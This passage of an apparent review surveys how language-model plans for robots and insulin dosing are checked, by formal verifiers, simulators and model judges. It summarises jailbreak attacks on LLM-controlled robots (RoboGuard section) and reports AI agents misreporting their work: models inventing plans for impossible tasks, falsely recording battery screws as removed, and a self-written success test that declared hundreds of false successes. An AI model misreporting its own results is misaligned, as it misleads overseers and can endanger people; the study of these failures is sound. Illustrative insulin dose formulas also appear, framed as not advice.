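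$$0 \le m \le 45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad m + 5 > 20$$

The second condition describes a violation, so any solution shows that the plan can break the rule. The solver might return $m = 16$, which means the plan would break the rule if lunch arrived at 12:16. If the plan instead waits to deliver the dose until the food is on the table, the gap is zero for every $m$. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which proves that the plan follows the rule for every arrival time in the range.

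The proof does not cover lunch at 12:50, because the range ends at 12:45. Solvers also have difficulty with complicated equations, including many models of how the body processes glucose, and may run out of time without an answer. A system might therefore use a solver to check the schedule and a simulator to check the effects on the body.

### Turning instructions into formal rules

All of these checks need rules that a program can apply, but people state rules in ordinary language. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses a language model to translate the rules into formulas, and a human expert has to approve each formula before the system uses it. Each task needs only one review, because the formulas stay the same while the model revises its plan.

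In one example, a driver must visit cities C and D before going to G. The model translated this as:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\neg g \;\mathbf{U}\; (c \wedge d)\big)$$

Here $g$, $c$ and $d$ each mean that the driver has already reached the corresponding city, $\neg$ means "not", and $\wedge$ means "and". A software library called Spot turned the formula into an automaton that tracks the cities the driver has visited and detects any route that breaks the rule. The solver Z3 checked conditions such as whether a road connected two cities.

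The model's first route was A–B–C–B–F–G, which skips D. The checker sent the route back with the rule it had broken. The model's second route passed the check. It went through C, returned to A, and reached D by way of E before continuing to G.

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking problems and 50 navigation problems. As in the training study by Verma and colleagues, naming the broken rule helped more than simply rejecting the plan. For large problems, SafePilot also splits the goal into parts, which raised the success rate further, but it still solved fewer problems as the number of blocks increased from 5 to 13. Any plan that SafePilot returns satisfies the formulas, but it may not return one. The planner could make up to 20 attempts in these tests, so the method can take many calls to the model in addition to the expert's time.

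SafePilot checks a complete plan each time, whereas an earlier system, the Safety Chip, checks each action as the model proposes it. Xu and colleagues point out that checking actions one at a time can leave the goal unreachable.

### Recognising an impossible request

A formal planner can sometimes prove that no acceptable plan exists. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) demonstrated this with Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands into linear temporal logic (LTL) and passes them to a planner that has a map. The researchers used it to direct a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces, each with eight landmarks, such as desks and elevators.

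Lang2LTL correctly translated 52 commands, 12 of which were impossible. An impossible command might tell the robot to visit a desk while avoiding the only corridor that leads to it. The planner aborted all 12. Code as Policies, which writes programs directly from instructions, produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 commands and did not explicitly identify the impossible ones. According to Li and colleagues, it handled reworded commands better than Lang2LTL.

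Lang2LTL's result depends on having a map of the building that the planner can search and, as with PDDL, on translating the request correctly.

An external check is especially valuable when a model invents a plan instead of reporting that it has none. Li and colleagues cite an industrial study in which a small model committed to fabricated plans for 21 of 22 tasks that had no answer. A separate acceptance program rejected all of these plans.

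### RoboGuard and deliberate attacks

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboGuard, a system designed to resist jailbreaking, the deliberate manipulation of a model into causing harm. A second language model, isolated from the user's potentially malicious prompts, turns general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings into temporal-logic rules for that setting. For example, a general rule against blocking emergency exits might become a rule against blocking a particular door.

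RoboGuard then compares these rules with the proposed plan. If they conflict, a program creates a plan that obeys the rules while staying as close as possible to what the user wanted. The system must have an up-to-date map and reason about it continually while the robot works, which requires more computation.

In simulated and physical experiments with jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%, without reducing performance on safe plans. Other tests have been less favourable. Li and colleagues cite RoboJailBench, on which RoboGuard reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 81% to 31%. A second type of attack, based on conceptual deception, still succeeded 94% of the time. The original result is therefore good evidence about the attacks in those experiments, but it does not establish how RoboGuard would perform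 against new ones.

### SafeGate and unsafe commands

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that starts checking earlier, before the model has written a plan. A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the person the robot is serving. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template, written by people in advance, for preventing it.

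Fixed rules then make the decision. SafeGate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It asks for more information if something critical is unknown, and if a hazard has no template, it asks the user to create one. If neither applies, it authorises the command and turns the templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. For Dana's dose, they might be:

- An *invariant*, which must hold throughout: her predicted glucose stays above 70 mg/dL.
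- A *guard*, which must hold before a particular action: before a bolus, the latest glucose reading is less than ten minutes old.
- An *abort condition*, which stops everything: the pump reports a blockage.

The planner is given this contract when it writes its plan. A program then works out the state after each step and uses Z3 to check it against the contract. If several attempts to repair the plan fail, SafeGate rejects the command after all. The same conditions apply while the robot is working, and the robot stops at the first violation.

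SafeGate was compared with other systems on about 230 commands. SELP is another system that uses temporal logic, and neither it nor RoboGuard can ask for clarification.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with one prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with one prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
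| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – |

GPT-4o alone also blocked every unsafe command, so SafeGate's advantage over it is that it accepted far more of the safe ones. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, questioning only 28% of them when it should have questioned them all.

The 0% comes from a test of 100 unsafe commands, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. It covers only the screening of commands. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts and the monitoring on a physical robot but report no success rates for either.

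RoboGuard's 39% measures something different from the figure of under 3% in its own experiments. The lower figure covers plans that a robot carried out under attack, while the 39% covers commands, including some whose danger did not match any existing rule. For example, "bring the bottle to the person" breaks no obvious rule, but it could be dangerous if nobody knows what is in the bottle. The comparison comes from SafeGate's developers, who created the test set.

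SafeGate has a similar weakness. Its fixed rules can act only on hazards that the language model has identified, so they cannot catch any that the model misses.

### What a proof takes for granted

Quartey identifies three questions about a robot's behaviour: whether it understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world is still accurate. A formal proof assumes that the answer to all three is yes.

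The written rules may not capture what people meant. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the obvious safety rule for a valve would have approved sabotaged factory programs that never finish. Such a program may never open the valve at the wrong moment, so it can satisfy the rule while leaving the factory without a working controller. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes missing rules as the main obstacle to formally checking plans, because nobody can list every danger in advance. Fixed limits on speed or location are much easier to write than rules that capture the intent of a new request.

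According to the same survey, a checker may also rely on information that nobody has confirmed. If an attacker or a faulty camera makes an occupied hall appear empty, the checker can use valid logic to prove from this false information that the café robot may cross the hall at full speed.

An action can also have unexpected effects even when the rules and the initial facts are correct. Bumping into a chair might spill Dana's pasta, or a wet floor might double the robot's stopping distance. Physical trials are the most direct way to find differences between the predicted and actual effects.

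### From simulation to hardware

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSkill*, measured how well success in simulation carried over to a physical robot. For each of eight tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl or opening a drawer, they rebuilt the real scene in a simulator from one human demonstration. A coding agent developed a program in the simulator, and they ran it unchanged on the robot. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 physical ones. On each task, the robot succeeded one or two fewer times out of ten than the simulation did.

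Of the 18 physical failures, six began with vision errors, some caused by reflections or overlapping objects. Eight occurred during contact, as when a brush lost hold of the block it was sweeping. In the other four, sensing errors made the program move on to the next stage too early or too late.

Other studies report similar drops in success from simulation to physical robots. *RESET* (2026), which also rebuilds scenes from a single demonstration, reports 97% success in simulation and 80% over 280 trials on four kinds of physical robot. Li and colleagues cite a third system whose programs solved ten tasks in reconstructed scenes and eight of those tasks on the real robot. In all three cases, the success rate on physical robots was between 80% and 86% of the rate in simulation.

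These simulators copied the scenes where the robots later worked, so a more generic simulator might do worse. The figures also measure success rather than safety, so they can't show how often a plan that was safe in simulation became dangerous on the robot.

Replaying old recordings is a weaker test than simulation because the recordings do not respond to the controller's actions. Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *EndoRSI*, using a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera that doctors use to look inside the body. The tube had to be lined up with an opening and pushed through. A coding agent built a controller from recordings of two simpler tasks, following a target and moving along a passage. The controller pushed the tube forward after predicting four times in a row that little bending was needed.

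When the agent replayed the recordings, the controller seemed to work as intended, since it would have pushed forward more often when its steering was accurate. On the physical endoscope, in an artificial test setup, all 16 attempts failed, ending in an emergency stop. The tube typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds. The recordings contained nothing like the situations these lunges created, and the controller could not stop on contact.

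Low error on recordings can be misleading in other ways. In an earlier test, Ng and colleagues tried a program that ignored the images and repeated the previous recorded action. Its error was lower than that of the trained controllers, even though it could not have steered an endoscope by itself.

For the next version, the agent used a different type of controller and added a separate limit on how quickly the forward command could increase, one of the simplest checks available. That version succeeded in 2 of 21 physical attempts, with five emergency stops. The team then used the results of physical trials to develop three more versions. None of them needed an emergency stop, and the last succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts. In later tests on pig tissue, human operators succeeded every time.

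## Can a language model do the checking?

Validators and simulators take skilled work to build, and they check only what their builders thought of. A language model is an appealing alternative because it can process any plan straight away and its training covers most hazards to some extent. It could read Dana's plan and judge whether it is safe. It could translate the plan, or her doctor's rules, into formal notation and leave the decision to a program. It could also use camera images after each step to judge whether the step worked. All three are called verification, but a model can be good at one and poor at another.

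### Judging the plan directly

A direct judge receives the plan and the situation as text and returns a verdict. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* compared such verdicts with people's. The two agreed on easy tasks, but the models systematically overrated plans in hard, safety-critical scenarios. A likely reason is that each step of a hard plan looks sensible by itself and the flaw lies in how the steps interact. For example, five units is a normal dose for Dana, and 12:45 is a normal time for lunch. A team that tests the judge on simple plans will therefore come to trust it on hard ones, where it is unreliable.

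In *VerAct*, Nguyen tested agents on rules such as medication limits and spending thresholds. Having the models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and arithmetic for 33.5%.

A dose limit could cause both kinds of error. Suppose Dana may have at most 10 units in any four hours. She took 4 units at 7:50 and 3 at 10:15, and the plan gives her 5 at 11:55. The first dose is by then more than four hours old, so the total is 8, which is within the limit. If she had taken the first dose at 8:00, it would still count, and the total of 12 would exceed the limit. A model has to work out which doses count and then add them up, which a few lines of ordinary code can do correctly every time.

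VerAct therefore lets the language model propose actions and has a symbolic checker, a program that applies written rules exactly, decide whether to allow them. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a rule. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time. A correct checker blocks every action that breaks its rules, so the absence of violations is expected. The success rate is more informative, because a checker that blocked nearly everything could also avoid violations.

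Direct judges are not always lenient. In the SafeGate comparison, GPT-4o with a single prompt accepted only about half of the safe commands.

### Translating the plan for a model checker

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave a language model a planning problem and a proposed plan in English to translate. The language model wrote a description of the states the plan passes through, with each action's preconditions and effects, and a temporal-logic formula requiring the plan to reach its goal eventually. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the formula held.

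The main result is an F1 score, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of approved plans that really were valid, and *recall* is the share of valid plans that the system approved:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With GPT-5 as the translator, precision was 99.44% and recall was 93.34%, for an F1 score of 96.3%. Ramani and colleagues also asked the same models to judge the plans directly.

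| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translating for the checker | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5, judging directly | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, translating for the checker | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% | 0% |

Both models did better without the checker. For GPT-5, the difference was mostly in recall, so the translation led it to reject good plans more often than to approve bad ones. With GPT-4o, about two in five approvals were wrong, which is worse than having no checker if people trust the result because it looks like a proof. The scores leave out cases where the checker gave no verdict because it could not read what the model had written.

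GPT-5 was nearly perfect at judging plans directly on problems that spelled out the rules for every action. Each plan was either valid or invalid, and judging it didn't require noticing an unstated danger, so this result doesn't contradict those from *Guardian Angels in the Wild* and VerAct.

The study leaves open whether the translations meant the right thing. It scored only the final verdicts, and a wrong translation can still produce the right verdict. In some cases, GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, which is the same problem that Planetarium found in GPT-4o's planning files. The goal formula was also much simpler than most safety rules. Dana's glucose floor, for example, should become:

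$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{glucose} > 70)$$

If the model writes **F** instead of **G**, the formula requires only that her glucose be above 70 at some point. It is 140 when the café plan starts, so the checker would correctly prove that the plan satisfies the formula, even though the formula is the wrong rule.

Translation still has advantages that an F1 score doesn't measure. A person can read and approve a formula once, as in SafePilot, and the checker will then apply it the same way to every revised plan, whereas a language model that judges plans directly makes a new judgment each time.

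### A formula that does little of the work

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines translation with direct judging. Its system translates a household instruction into a temporal logic formula, then a language model with the formula's terms in its prompt checks each action in the plan alongside its neighbours. No model checker tests the plan against the formula. The language model can keep an action, move it, remove it or add a missing step before it. In a plan for making tea, it would detect that the robot pours the tea twice and never adds a tea bag.

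The formula for a short version of that task requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve at some point, but it doesn't specify the order. A robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

The table compares plans by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, after different kinds of checking. It shows the average number of errors per plan, measured against a reference plan.

| Checker | Steps out of order | Steps missing |
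|---|---|---|
| None | 16.48 | 10.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with the formula | 15.12 | 11.18 |
| Claude, with the formula | 9.47 | 10.17 |
| Claude, without the formula | 9.80 | 10.25 |

Almost all of the improvement came from Claude's judgement. When the small model checked its own plans, it fixed few of the ordering errors and left more steps missing than before. Claude was much stronger than the planner, so its result shows that a capable model can correct a weak one, which is different from a model catching its own mistakes.

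The error counts are crude because they compare the plans position by position. One extra step near the beginning can make every later step count as out of order. But after Claude's corrections, the average plan was still missing about ten of the steps in the reference.

### Judging whether an action worked

A robot can follow a sound plan and still fail to grasp an object. Software normally returns an error when a command fails, but a slipped cup produces no error message. Many systems therefore show a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask it whether the attempt succeeded.

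*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so its error rates on successes and failures averaged 23%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

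Accuracy can be misleading when most of the test cases are failures, because a model that labels nearly everything a failure will still score well. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. In FailBench, it labelled all 30 failures from the same source as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. All five specialised detectors did worse than the general models they were built from, some slightly and some clearly.

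The models were good at judging whether a robot had succeeded when that depended on which object had moved, but bad at it when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind. In one attempt, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.

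Picking out the relevant evidence for the model helps somewhat. Cropping the images to the part that settled the question raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, found a larger effect. Its judge agreed with people 89–97% of the time when a separate step had first extracted the relevant evidence, compared with 58–72% when it received the raw screenshots.

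Some judges are much more accurate within their own systems. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a robot system that automatically runs an evaluator after every manipulation. The evaluator reads a condition that the finished action should meet and that is hidden from the planner. Li and colleagues report that the evaluator's verdict was right at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints.

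### How much an accurate judge is worth

A judge lets a robot retry a failed step, and Wang, Wang and colleagues derive how much this helps. Let $p$ be the chance that a step works, $\alpha$ the chance that the evaluator is right, and $k$ the maximum number of attempts. The robot retries whenever the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which happens with probability:

$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

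The chance that the step ends in a real success is then:

$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

With $p = 0.85$ and up to five attempts per step, the formula gives these results:

| Evaluator | One step succeeds | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 85% | 4% |
| Right 77% of the time | 94.7% | 34% |
| Right 93.3% of the time | 98.7% | 77% |
| Always right | 99.99% | 99.8% |

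Even a mediocre evaluator helps a lot in this calculation, but only because retrying is harmless and each attempt starts afresh. If the evaluator wrongly reports that a robot failed to pick up a cup, the robot loses a few seconds, but the same mistake about Dana's pump gives her a second dose. False alarms can be a serious problem even for ordinary robots. Li and colleagues cite a simulation study in which, even with a detector that caught every failure, unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit once false alarms exceeded 2–3%.

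### Mistaking failure for success

In several studies, judges erred mainly by approving work that hadn't succeeded. In all six of its errors, Thea accepted a step that had failed or wasn't finished. Li and colleagues also describe a judge in RoboTwin 2.0, a system for generating robot training data, that accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's reasoning and found that the model often identified the doubtful detail but still answered "success". That was an informal reading of one model. RoboFAC shows that a judge can also lean towards rejecting work that succeeded.

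Changing a judge's instructions may only replace one kind of error with the other. In one test that Li and colleagues review, a judge accepted 26.1% of failures as successes. Rewording the instructions cut this to zero on the same clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

The consequences are worse when an agent acts on its own verdict. In *RAPID*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked language models to direct a robot to remove the last five screws from the cover of an electric-car battery, and to update an inventory. When the models had to find the right command among 39 general services, they failed in 13 of 30 trials. In 11 of those failures, the model recorded all five screws as removed although at most one was gone. A person or another robot relying on that inventory could make a dangerous mistake with an 800-volt battery.

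Two small Qwen models produced all 11 false reports. GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error twice, removing the screws without recording it. When the researchers provided a dedicated tool for removing screws, none of the three models failed in 30 trials. The researchers attribute this partly to updating the inventory only after confirming the physical action, but the models also had far fewer commands to choose from.

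False reports can also spread from one task to the next. In one experiment in *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 practised robot tasks without an outside judge and had to write its own test for success. It calibrated the test on 16 attempts. Three of them failed, and in all three the object happened not to move, so the calibration included no examples of an object that moved to the wrong place.

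It then declared success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Each declaration ended the attempt, so the robot usually didn't try again. The agent also saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores varied a lot between identical runs in this benchmark, so the faulty test may not explain the whole gap, but it clearly stopped hundreds of attempts too early. *AGM* (2026) also identifies unverified entries in memory as the main source of failure in repetitive robot tasks.

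### When a second opinion adds something

A model's judgement is most useful when it draws on information the planner lacked or ignored. Suppose Dana mentions that she has been vomiting all morning. She may not keep the pasta down, and then five units of insulin could be dangerous. If nobody wrote a rule about vomiting, the plan will pass the schema, validator and simulator, but a language model reading her message might flag the risk.

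A second call to the same model can help even though the planner has already read the same message, because asking a different question can change the answer. In Grover's small study of GPT-6 Astra, asking the model before the arm moved whether it would carry out the instruction would have stopped every harmful trial and allowed the harmless versions.

New observations also help a model check its work. In the physical tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra used a new image to notice and correct a mistake in at least 9 of 25 episodes. Li and colleagues describe a simulated flying robot whose agent could move the camera to inspect the result when it was unsure, and false declarations of success fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials.

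A judge is much less useful if it relies on the same faulty sensor reading as the planner, or on the planner's own account of events. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with recordings of robots that were losing progress. Adding a false report of progress to the log made judges abandon a correct verdict 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line did. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect.

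Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem. In FailBench, a majority vote of the best three models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, even though the models tested mostly made different mistakes.

A lenient judge is more dangerous when the planner can revise rejected plans and try again. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of unsafe plans, and the planner keeps proposing new unsafe plans until one passes. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten unsafe plans is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

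It therefore makes sense to let fixed programs enforce every written rule and to let a language model raise further objections without being able to overrule them. *VReAct* (2026) similarly runs a fixed check first, then an optional model judge. In a small question-answering pilot, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections. With this arrangement, a lenient judge can't let through anything the fixed checks would block, but an overcautious one can still do harm by blocking the insulin Dana needs if she eats the pasta.

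## What happens when a language model plans insulin doses?

Insulin is a demanding case for all of these checks because both too much and too little can be dangerous, and the right amount changes with meals, exercise and illness. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death, while too little lets glucose rise, which can also become an emergency. Researchers have used language models to write a day's plan for a patient to follow and to propose individual doses for a pump, but the two main studies tested these uses on simulated patients.

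### Sensor, controller and pump

An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, links a sensor and a pump like Dana's through a controller. The controller, usually conventional control software, compares the sensor's estimate with a target called the *set point* and has the pump deliver small amounts of insulin throughout the day.

The user still has to help the controller at meals, because food can raise glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. A controller that responds only after the sensor shows a rise will start too late. Every artificial pancreas approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the user to add insulin for meals (Banerjee and Gupta, 2025, *Personalized open world plan generation for safety-critical human centered autonomous systems*).

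The user also has to tell the system about exercise. Users typically change the set point and eat a snack with about 7 g of carbohydrate half an hour beforehand. The main concern is low glucose after aerobic exercise, such as a long run, and high glucose after interval training. Pregnancy changes the body's response to insulin for months, and none of the approved systems that Banerjee and Gupta discuss was designed for it.

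### The arithmetic of a meal

The basic formula for a mealtime dose is:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{carbohydrate ratio}} - \text{active insulin}$$

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Active insulin, also called insulin on board, is insulin from earlier doses that is still lowering glucose.

This is a simplified illustration, not dosing advice. On another day, Dana is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. She needs one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, has 1.5 units still active, and her glucose is 120 mg/dL. The formula gives 60/10 − 1.5 = 4.5 units. With the 1.5 units still active, she has six units to cover the meal, and her glucose should eventually return to about 120.

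If the planner ignores the 1.5 units of insulin still active, it gives her six new units, for a total of 7.5. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra 1.5 units lower it by a further 60 mg/dL, which leaves her at about 60 mg/dL, below the limit of 70.

When glucose is already high, the dose also needs a correction. *AIDCare*, a prototype for diabetes care, puts everything into one formula:

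$$\text{dose} = \min\left(D_{\max},\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{ratio}} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{\text{sensitivity}} - \text{active insulin}\right)\right)$$

Here $G$ is the current glucose and sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers it. The formula never returns a negative dose or one above the cap $D_{\max}$. If Dana starts at 200 with a target of 120, the formula gives 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units.

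Banerjee and Gupta give separate formulas for meals and corrections, each of which subtracts active insulin. If a planner applies both together and adds the results, it subtracts the same 1.5 units twice and gets 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 units. Dana's glucose would then stay too high.

Active insulin is also the one quantity in the formula that nobody can measure or count, so software has to estimate it from earlier doses. Banerjee and Gupta use part of the Bergman Minimal Model, a standard set of equations for glucose and insulin:

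$$\frac{dy}{dt} = z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -2k_1 z - k_1^2 y + k_1^2 u, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{iob}}{dt} = -n\,\text{iob} + p_1(y + I_b)$$

In these equations, $u$ is the insulin delivered, $y$ and $z$ are internal quantities that no sensor can measure, and $I_b$ is a background level. The constant $k_1$ determines how quickly insulin spreads from under the skin, while $n$ and $p_1$ vary between patients. When the researchers fitted the equations to records from real pump users, $k_1$ was about a quarter lower in 24 pregnant women than in ten other people with type 1 diabetes. The same dose would therefore take effect more slowly in the pregnant women, and a plan based on an average patient would mistime their insulin.

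Language models can get even the simple formula wrong. Banerjee and Gupta gave GPT o4 mini six meals with correct doses, then asked for the dose for 45 g of carbohydrate, with a ratio of 5 g per unit and two units of insulin still active. The correct dose is 45/5 − 2 = 7 units, but the model added the two units instead of subtracting them and recommended 11. Across 100 prompts of this kind, it came within 10% of the right answer on 68%, compared with 86% for Llama 2 and 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A calculator tool would eliminate this kind of error, provided the model passed it the right numbers.

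### Planning a day that the device wasn't designed for

In the main experiment, each plan covered 24 hours. A plan might lower the set point at night, schedule meals and their doses, and include a correction dose for the patient to take if the sensor reads above 180. The patient carries out these steps while the conventional controller keeps adjusting the pump.

Banerjee and Gupta wrote 20 requests about ordinary days, which they call closed-world cases, and 102 about situations that a device's designers had not tested, which they call open-world cases. The open-world cases covered exercise, pregnancy and departures from an earlier plan. In one, a user who has been following a meal plan wants a piece of tiramisu. A plan counted as safe if simulated glucose was below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the day.

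The full system works as follows:

1. A program fits the insulin equations to the person's recent data.
2. A language model predicts how active insulin will change. The researchers had fine-tuned this model on 20,000 examples from a simulator.
3. Google's Bard chatbot uses the prediction to write a plan.
4. A simulator runs the plan on a virtual patient with the fitted equations and measures the time below 70.
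5. If the plan fails, a person puts the result into a new prompt and the system tries again. If it has no safe plan after two rounds, it switches to a fail-safe that turns off the automation.

The table shows the share of safe plans.

| System | Ordinary days | Open-world cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4 mini alone | 20% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 25% | 30.4% |
| Llama 2 alone | 50% | 40.2% |
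| Full system with Phi 2 | 90% | 69.6% |
| Full system with Llama 2 | 100% | 91.2% |

With Llama 2, the full system produced safe plans for 93 of the 102 open-world cases. Making a new plan took about a minute on average, which is fast enough for most decisions about insulin. Patients also had to take fewer actions, an average of six a day instead of eight or nine.

These are old models, and newer ones might do much better without help. Surprisingly, Llama 2 did best of the three unaided models despite being the oldest, and the study does not explain why. The full system had another advantage, since it could revise its plans using the same safety metric that determined its score.

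### Fine-tuning and the simulator check

Banerjee and Gupta removed parts of the Llama 2 system one at a time to find out what each contributed.

| Version | Ordinary days | Open-world cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 91.2% |
| No feedback on the plan's length | 100% | 87.2% |
| No examples of the insulin equations for the chatbot | 85% | 81.4% |
| No simulator check | 75% | 61.8% |
| No fine-tuning | 100% | 39.2% |

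The simulator check, which the paper describes as the most important part, mattered most only on ordinary days. In the open-world cases, removing the check lowered performance by 29 percentage points, while removing fine-tuning lowered it by 52. With the simulator's feedback but no fine-tuning, the system produced one fewer safe plan than Llama 2 did alone. GPT-4 likewise gained little from a validator's feedback on the disguised Blocksworld puzzles.

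For a patient, though, the check may still matter more than the fine-tuning. Without the check, 38% of the open-world plans were unsafe, and nothing would have stopped the patient from following them. The simulator could still reject unsafe plans from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, so most of that model's failures should have ended in the fail-safe. That system would often be useless, but less likely to injure anyone than one without the check.

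The reported fail-safe rates only partly support this reasoning. With Llama 2, the full system used the fail-safe in 8.4% of open-world cases, close to the 8.8% for which it found no safe plan. With Phi 2, it produced a safe plan in 69.6% of cases and used the fail-safe in 11.2%, which leaves about 19% unexplained. According to the paper, any plan issued outside the fail-safe is guaranteed to be safe. Either the system issued some unsafe plans or the rates come from different sets of runs. Different runs seem more likely, because neither 8.4% nor 11.2% is a whole number of cases out of 102.

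The fail-safe rates on ordinary days were 3% with Llama 2 and 4.3% with Phi 2. Banerjee and Gupta acknowledge that limiting the system to two rounds may trigger the fail-safe unnecessarily.

### Less time below 70, with more insulin

The study also compared how long glucose stayed too low under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time below 70 mg/dL | Minutes per day | Average set point | Correction insulin |
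|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and controller | 4.4% | 63 | 105 mg/dL | 5.4 units |
| Language model added, closed world | 8.8% | 127 | 100 mg/dL | 5.6 units |
| Language model and verifier, open world | 3.0% | 43 | 75 mg/dL | 11.6 units |

Adding a language model in the closed-world setting doubled the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL. The version with the verifier did best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect because the setting changed too. Its advantage over the person and controller is also small compared with the standard deviation between cases, which was 4.2 percentage points for the person and controller.

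The doses behind the best result are concerning. The average set point was only 5 mg/dL above the hypoglycaemia limit, and the patients received twice as much correction insulin. Banerjee and Gupta present these as novel actions the system discovered. But when they used the fitted equations to reproduce real patients' glucose, the typical error was 11 to 13 mg/dL, so a real patient whose simulated glucose is 75 mg/dL could easily be below 70.

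### What the safety guarantee covers

The paper states its safety rule in two ways that do not agree. The temporal-logic formula, **G** (glucose > 70), forbids even one reading at or below 70. The scoring threshold allows glucose below 70 for up to 4% of the day, or about 58 minutes. A plan that keeps Dana at 65 for 50 minutes would break the formula, with a robustness of −5, but still count as safe. A plan that kept her at 40 for 50 minutes would also count as safe, although it would be a medical emergency. A threshold for time below range therefore needs to be paired with an absolute minimum.

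Banerjee and Gupta also tried to obtain a mathematical guarantee. They used a neural network to look for a *control Lyapunov–barrier function*, which assigns a number $V$ to each state of the body. Its main condition is:

$$\dot{V} + \lambda V < 0$$

Here $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the plan runs, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If the conditions on $V$ hold throughout a safe region, a patient who starts inside that region can't leave it. The study counted a plan as guaranteed if the network's error on this condition became small enough within 300 rounds of training, and 89.1% of the full system's open-world plans met this test.

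The word "guaranteed" is probably too strong. The program calculates the error along a simulated glucose path, and a small error on that path does not prove that the condition holds for every state in the region. Even a complete proof would apply only to the simulated patient.

That limit matters when a plan involves exercise. Banerjee and Gupta note that medical research has not yet fully described how exercise changes the body's response to insulin. The inputs they list for their simulator include meals, insulin and starting glucose, but not exercise. A third of the open-world cases involved exercise, and it is unclear how the simulator could establish that those plans were safe. The researchers say that language models can't currently offer the guarantees that certification would require, and that people should not use them to plan insulin doses until research has advanced.

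### A model that proposes each dose

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (July 2026) uses a language model as the controller. Its system, LLM-T1D, proposes insulin doses without meal announcements.

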